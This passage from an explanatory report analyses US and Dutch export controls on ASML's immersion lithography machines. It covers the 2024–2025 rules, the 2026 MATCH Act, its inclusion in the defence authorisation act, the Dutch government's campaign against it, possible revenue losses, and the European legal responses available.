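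If ASML first sends the machine to Taiwan, it needs a Dutch licence for that export. Sending the machine on to the Footnote 5 company then requires an American licence. ASML's Dutch headquarters does not exempt this second shipment, because the rule expressly covers 3B993 equipment that companies based in exempted countries ship from outside Country Group A:5.

The last route is a sale between Chinese factories. If a factory legally bought a 1980i to make older chips and then sells it to a Footnote 5 company, the sale needs an American licence, even though the original export from the Netherlands may not have needed one. Moving a machine from a warehouse to the factory it was bought for does not count as a transfer.

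BIS may grant these licences. It reviews an application case by case if a foreign-made product that performs the same function does not need a licence under the section, unless the company's own Entity List entry provides otherwise. A 1980i shipped directly from the Netherlands seems to be such a product. If so, the exemption for Dutch exports also weakens the case for refusing an identical machine shipped via Taiwan.

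In January 2025, BIS extended the Footnote 5 FDPR and the matching 0% provision to any factory in Macau or a D:5 country that produces advanced logic or DRAM chips, whether or not the factory is on the Entity List. BIS's 2026 text keeps that extension and still includes 3B993, so a 1980i bound for a Footnote 5 company remains under American jurisdiction. The licence requirements in the table date from December 2024. The change to them that BIS described in January 2025 requires Chinese-owned exporters to get licences for more types of equipment, and it does not alter the four results.

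### Upgrades and servicing

The December rule also dealt with machines already in China. BIS added controls on parts, software and technology that improve the productivity of DUV machines. In January 2025 it added controls on those that improve the machines' resolution or overlay. Better overlay could make an older immersion machine more useful for advanced chips without a new scanner being shipped.

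Two of the new red flags concern servicing. Red Flag 22 applies when a company receives a request to service a machine and is unsure whether the machine's original export had the necessary licence from the United States or another government. Red Flag 23 applies when someone has altered the machine after delivery for a more advanced use that would normally need a licence. In either case, the company must resolve the doubt before doing the work.

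But the rule did not give Washington the general control over Dutch servicing that it had sought in the spring. An American-made upgrade for a 1980i at a Footnote 5 company needs a US licence, but a part made in the Netherlands that ASML ships from there does not need one under the Footnote 5 rule, even if it contains a chip that makes it subject to the EAR. The Dutch government still had to decide how much support ASML could give these customers.

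### ASML's assessment and the Dutch additions of April 2025

ASML gave no figure for the effect of the December rule when BIS released it. ASML (2024) wrote that day that it was still assessing the consequences but did not expect them to change its long-term scenarios for the industry. Those scenarios are based on worldwide demand for wafers rather than on where the factories are. ASML's expectation is reasonable over a decade if factories elsewhere buy its machines to make the chips that Chinese factories cannot, but it is of little use for estimating sales to China in any particular year.

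BIS expected the whole rule, including its new controls on memory chips, to produce only 75 additional licence applications a year. The exemptions probably explain much of that low number.

In January 2025 Klever announced that the Netherlands would again extend its licensing list from 1 April, mainly to cover certain measuring and inspection equipment. Chipmakers use this equipment to find defects and check how accurately layers line up, and they depend on it heavily when making advanced chips with repeated DUV exposures. BIS had put equipment of this kind under 3B993 in December 2024. ASML sells such equipment as well as scanners, so from April 2025 it also had to apply to the CDIU before exporting the listed types outside the EU.

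## 2025 and 2026: the MATCH Act and the Dutch campaign against it

By spring 2025 ASML needed a Dutch licence to send any immersion machine to China, but it rarely needed an American one for a machine shipped from Veldhoven. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would end that arrangement. It would give allied governments 150 days to adopt controls as strict as Washington's, and would put their toolmakers under American licensing if they did not. As of 7 December 2026 it had not become law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

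### The rules already in force

In August 2026, Part 734 of the EAR still contained the equipment FDPR, the Footnote 5 FDPR and the accompanying zero de minimis thresholds. ASML escapes most of their effect because the Netherlands is on the exempted-country list.

In September 2025, BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. Until then, the restrictions applied to the companies named on the list, and a separately incorporated subsidiary could often buy what its parent could not. For ASML, the rule mattered most for goods made in the United States, such as Cymer parts, because the exemption for Dutch exporters does not cover them. BIS suspended the rule for one year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Unless BIS has extended the suspension, the rule has applied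 again since 10 November 2026.

In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of five toolmakers: ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The committee found that Chinese customers bought $38 billion of equipment from the five in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 and about 39% of their combined sales. The sales were largely legal. The committee blamed differences between American, Japanese and Dutch rules, which let foreign toolmakers supply some Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not. The total includes tools for older chips, so it is a poor measure of how much China's advanced factories gained. But it gave Congress a simple argument that two years of controls had not reduced the trade.

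### What the bill would do

Members of the House introduced the bill as H.R. 8170 on 2 April 2026, and its Senate counterpart is S. 4281. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the House bill on 22 April. *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in the American Institute of Physics' tracker of science legislation, lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors.

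The original text of the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) imposes controls on types of machine and on particular factories.

The machine controls apply to all of China and a few other countries, including Russia and Iran. They cover all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay", so they treat the 1980i and the 2000i alike. This overrules BIS's decision of December 2024 not to control the 1970i and 1980i countrywide. The controls also cover everything that already needs an American licence for any destination in those countries. They cover everything under codes 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 too, unless officials decide otherwise. Officials must add any other tool that no country of concern makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's.

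The factory controls are broader, applying to any "applicable item", which means anything that is or can be made subject to the EAR. This includes products of American technology, anything with more than 0% controlled American content, and anything containing a chip presumed to come from American tools or technology. Few, if any, ASML products would fall outside this definition. The controls cover factories that make advanced-node chips in China, plus any factory that certain companies own, control or have ever owned. Those companies include the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and Hua Hong, as well as Huawei and every Chinese maker of chip equipment. They also include these companies' affiliates, joint-venture partners and joint research partners under formal agreements, which makes the coverage much broader than the 50% test in the affiliates rule.

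The bill's restrictions would apply to these companies whatever their factories make. A DUV machine without immersion needs no licence under the resolution limit in the Dutch regulation, but the bill would bar ASML from selling one even to a Hua Hong plant that makes older types of chips.

Both kinds of control extend to servicing, which the bill defines as in-person or remote work, including installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and advice on good maintenance practice. The United States would have jurisdiction because the machine is an applicable item, even if the engineer was Dutch and the spare part European. The United States tried and failed to obtain this control over Dutch servicing in 2024.

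The bill exempts a factory in China from the machine controls if the factory already exists when the bill becomes law and a company based outside the countries of concern owns and operates it. A new foreign-owned factory would not be exempt.

The table compares the position of goods and services that ASML supplies from the Netherlands. It assumes that the machines contain no more than 25% controlled American content and that the Dutch government does not adopt the controls in the bill.

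| What ASML supplies | Now | Under the original bill |
|---|---|---|
| A new 2000i for any Chinese-owned factory | Dutch licence | Also a US licence, which BIS would refuse |
| A new 1980i for a Chinese-owned factory making 28-nanometre chips | Dutch licence | Also a US licence, which BIS would refuse |
| Repair of a 1980i at an SMIC factory by a Dutch engineer with Dutch parts | Dutch licence for listed parts | Also a US licence, which BIS would refuse |
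| A new 1980i for an existing South Korean-owned factory in China | Dutch licence | Normally no change |

### The 150 days

The State Department and BIS would have 60 days to list the covered machines and factories, and would have to start negotiating with allies at once. Within 150 days they would have to certify that every allied country making such equipment had adopted matching controls, or give Congress a list of those that had not. For any country on that list, they "shall issue regulations" imposing the American controls directly. They could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy agreed and the ally was already taking verifiable steps. If Trump signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the deadline would be 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full extension.

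The Netherlands could avoid American licensing requirements only by adopting a policy of refusing licences. This is a larger demand than in 2024, when it only had to add two machines to its own control list and could still decide each application on its merits. Such a policy would also be hard to reconcile with the official Dutch position that export policy is country-neutral.

If the Dutch government refused, the bill would give Washington two options. BIS could claim jurisdiction over the finished machine, using the FDPR, the 0% de minimis threshold and the presumption about chips. Or it could restrict what ASML does with essential components that are already under American jurisdiction, with Cymer's light sources the obvious candidate. BIS could allow their export to Veldhoven on condition that ASML did not put them in machines for China, without having to establish that a Dutch machine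 is subject to American law.

The controls could end for a country that later adopted its own, and BIS would have to reimpose them if that country weakened its policy. The act would expire after five years.

### How the bill reached the defence act

In July lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the defence authorisation act, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the act by mid-October.

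Reiners (2026) argues in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that even then the MATCH Act looked unlikely to become law, and attributes its revival to a scandal over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China through Singapore. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had persuaded Trump and the cabinet to be lenient about export controls, but he lost much of that influence because of the scandal. ASML had nothing to do with the smuggling, but the MATCH Act was moving through Congress alongside the bills on Nvidia's chips.

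Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the package for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. Congress was due to vote later in December.

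Faisal reports that the negotiators kept the 150 days but softened the servicing provision from an outright ban to a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission to service restricted tools in China. The original text already required a licence, with a policy of denial, so the concession presumably removes or loosens that policy. The change could help ASML a lot or hardly at all, depending on how BIS used its discretion. Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, still described the bill on 7 December as barring ASML from servicing machines it had already sold.

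### The case for the bill

Supporters' main complaint is that allied controls are uneven. The bill's opening section says adversaries are "exploiting gaps" and calls for a level playing field. American makers of etching and inspection tools lose orders to foreign rivals when only they must refuse a customer. This argument about lost orders is much weaker for lithography, because no American company makes competing scanners. For ASML's main products, supporters have to argue from security, as Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, did: "don't send equipment to make those chips to China".

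The security argument is stronger for machines that are transferred after sale. A 1980i bought for 28-nanometre chips is just as useful in an advanced factory, and the existing American rule on transfers within China works only if someone discovers the transfer. A ban by type of machine removes the need to trust the buyer, but it also cuts off factories that actually make older chips.

The bill's limits on servicing would probably have the most effect. An export ban cannot remove the machines China already has, but those machines need calibration, parts and software for as long as they run. Opponents can reply that ASML is contracted to do this work, and that Chinese factories would put more effort into learning to do it themselves. ASML's engineers may also be among the few outsiders who can see what the machines are being used for. None of these points helps a government that wants to make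 those factories less productive soon.

### The case against it

The Dutch government's first objection concerns sovereignty. "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy," Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the minister for foreign trade, said in December. Supporters can answer that the bill gives allies time to act for themselves, but it also dictates what they must do, so allies would mostly be choosing whether they or the United States block the sales.

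Reiners also warns of retaliation. If ASML abandoned its Chinese customers on American orders, Beijing might punish the Netherlands to discourage others from siding with Washington. Reiners cites the precedent of 2025, when China restricted rare earth exports in response to American trade measures. But those restrictions hurt European companies too, so staying out of the dispute had not protected them.

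ASML has called the bill a bad idea that would speed up the development of China's own equipment, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技. Dutch members of parliament similarly told Congress that the restrictions could undermine the technological lead they are supposed to protect, The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports. The bill's drafters tried to address this risk by treating Chinese toolmakers' plants as covered facilities, which would deny them foreign components. China was already trying to replace foreign tools long before the bill, and either side can only guess how much a ban would speed this up.

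As under the December 2024 rule, a single chip would be enough to bring a machine under American control, so the older warning that foreign companies will replace American technology still barely applies to ASML's current machines.

### How much ASML could lose

ASML's sales to Chinese customers were about €9.5 billion in 2025, based on the 29.1% share of sales in its annual report. The company expects China to account for around 20% of sales in 2026, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%* (Pascoe, 2026) puts the current share at around half, but China came close to that level only in individual quarters of 2024.

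IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. That is close to ASML's total 2025 sales in China, so it is best read as an upper limit. Pascoe reports that JPMorgan's analysts expect less damage, estimating that the act would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% and its earnings per share by about 12%. In their worst case, ASML would lose up to half its revenue from servicing immersion machines in China, and Chinese demand for its less advanced equipment would fall by about a third.

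If China still provided a fifth of ASML's sales in 2028, a 10% loss would leave about half of its business there. Sjoerdsma has told parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. That could happen under the original text if officials used all their powers to add machines and factories to the lists, but JPMorgan evidently does not expect them to.

ASML could survive either outcome. Demand for AI chips lifted its sales to a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its net profit rose to €5 billion from €2.1 billion a year earlier. That makes it harder to argue that the bill would cripple the company, though a loss of several billion euros a year would still be large.

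### The Dutch campaign

Dutch ministers began with quiet persuasion. Members of the cabinet went to Washington twice within a short period in or shortly before June 2026, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). On the later trip, Sjoerdsma met Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, and sounded mainly irritated afterwards. Dutch IT Channel's *Minister Sjoerdsma spreekt in Washington over exportrestricties ASML* also covers the meeting. In June the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to coordinate chip and AI supply chains and rely less on China. Darroch writes that the government hoped this would convince Congress that it was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions.

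It did not work, and by November the Dutch government had changed its tone. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 18 November that the government had told Politico the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". The minister added that the bill was not certain to pass but that the cabinet was preparing in case it did, and was working closely with Brussels because the bill would affect the whole EU.

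The next day Prime Minister Rob Jetten promised to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which the Netherlands would attend as a guest. Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable", according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026). He also described lithography as one of the few technologies for which both the Americans and the Chinese depend on Europe.

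In early December the lower house of parliament took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026). On 4 December Jetten said that the cabinet would send its own letter and that Europe was acting together, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026). Three days later Sjoerdsma cut short an official visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying in Washington. "The Netherlands cannot accept this law coming into effect," said the minister, who had claimed good progress in the talks only a month earlier.

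China also opposes the bill. Chow reported in July that Beijing had denounced the plan to put the three measures in the defence act as a threat to global supply chains. China's opposition is awkward for the Dutch government, which wants Congress to see its objections as those of an ally.

### What happens if ASML obeys only the Dutch government

A Dutch licence permits an export but does not require it. If the Netherlands approved a sale and the United States prohibited it, ASML could cancel the sale without breaking Dutch export law.

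If ASML shipped the machine anyway, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 would allow a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $100 million for a $50 million scanner. Individuals who broke the rules wilfully could face up to 20 years in prison. BIS could also issue a denial order, which forbids others to supply a company with anything subject to the EAR. After BIS issued one against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. A denial order against ASML would cut it off from American parts, including Cymer's light sources. But it would also hurt American chipmakers that depend on ASML's machines, so fines or a restriction on components are more credible threats.

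ASML would have little chance of overturning the regulations in an American court, because the bill adopts a section of the 2018 act that exempts export controls from the usual requirements for public comment and from most ordinary judicial review.

One of two possible responses under European law is the EU's 1996 blocking statute, which has been used against American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex and lets them sue for losses those laws cause. The European Commission could propose adding the MATCH Act to the annex, but ASML would then face penalties in Europe if it complied with the act and in the United States if it did not. The statute also could not force BIS to allow exports of Cymer lasers.

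The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, applies when another country uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state adopt a particular policy. The 150-day deadline fits that description fairly well. The EU could respond with tariffs or with limits on American companies' access to public contracts and services markets. The Commission normally has up to four months to investigate, and the member states then need about two more to decide by qualified majority whether coercion has taken place. Because this process can take about six months, the American deadline would pass first unless the EU started early.

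A Dutch court ruled on a similar conflict in 1982, when the Reagan administration was trying to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, withheld an order because of the embargo. The court, in The Hague, told it to deliver, finding that the United States had no jurisdiction over the sale under international law. Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions that November, after months of protest from European governments.

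The Dutch government could also try to persuade the White House not to enforce the act. Reiners expects Trump to have considerable discretion and a motive to use it, since the president wants good relations with Xi. Under the original text, officials could certify that Dutch controls had "the same practical effect" as the American ones, or interpret the lists of machines and factories narrowly. This leniency would last only as long as the administration wanted it to. Trump's term ends in January 2029, but an act signed in December 2026 would remain in force until December 2031.
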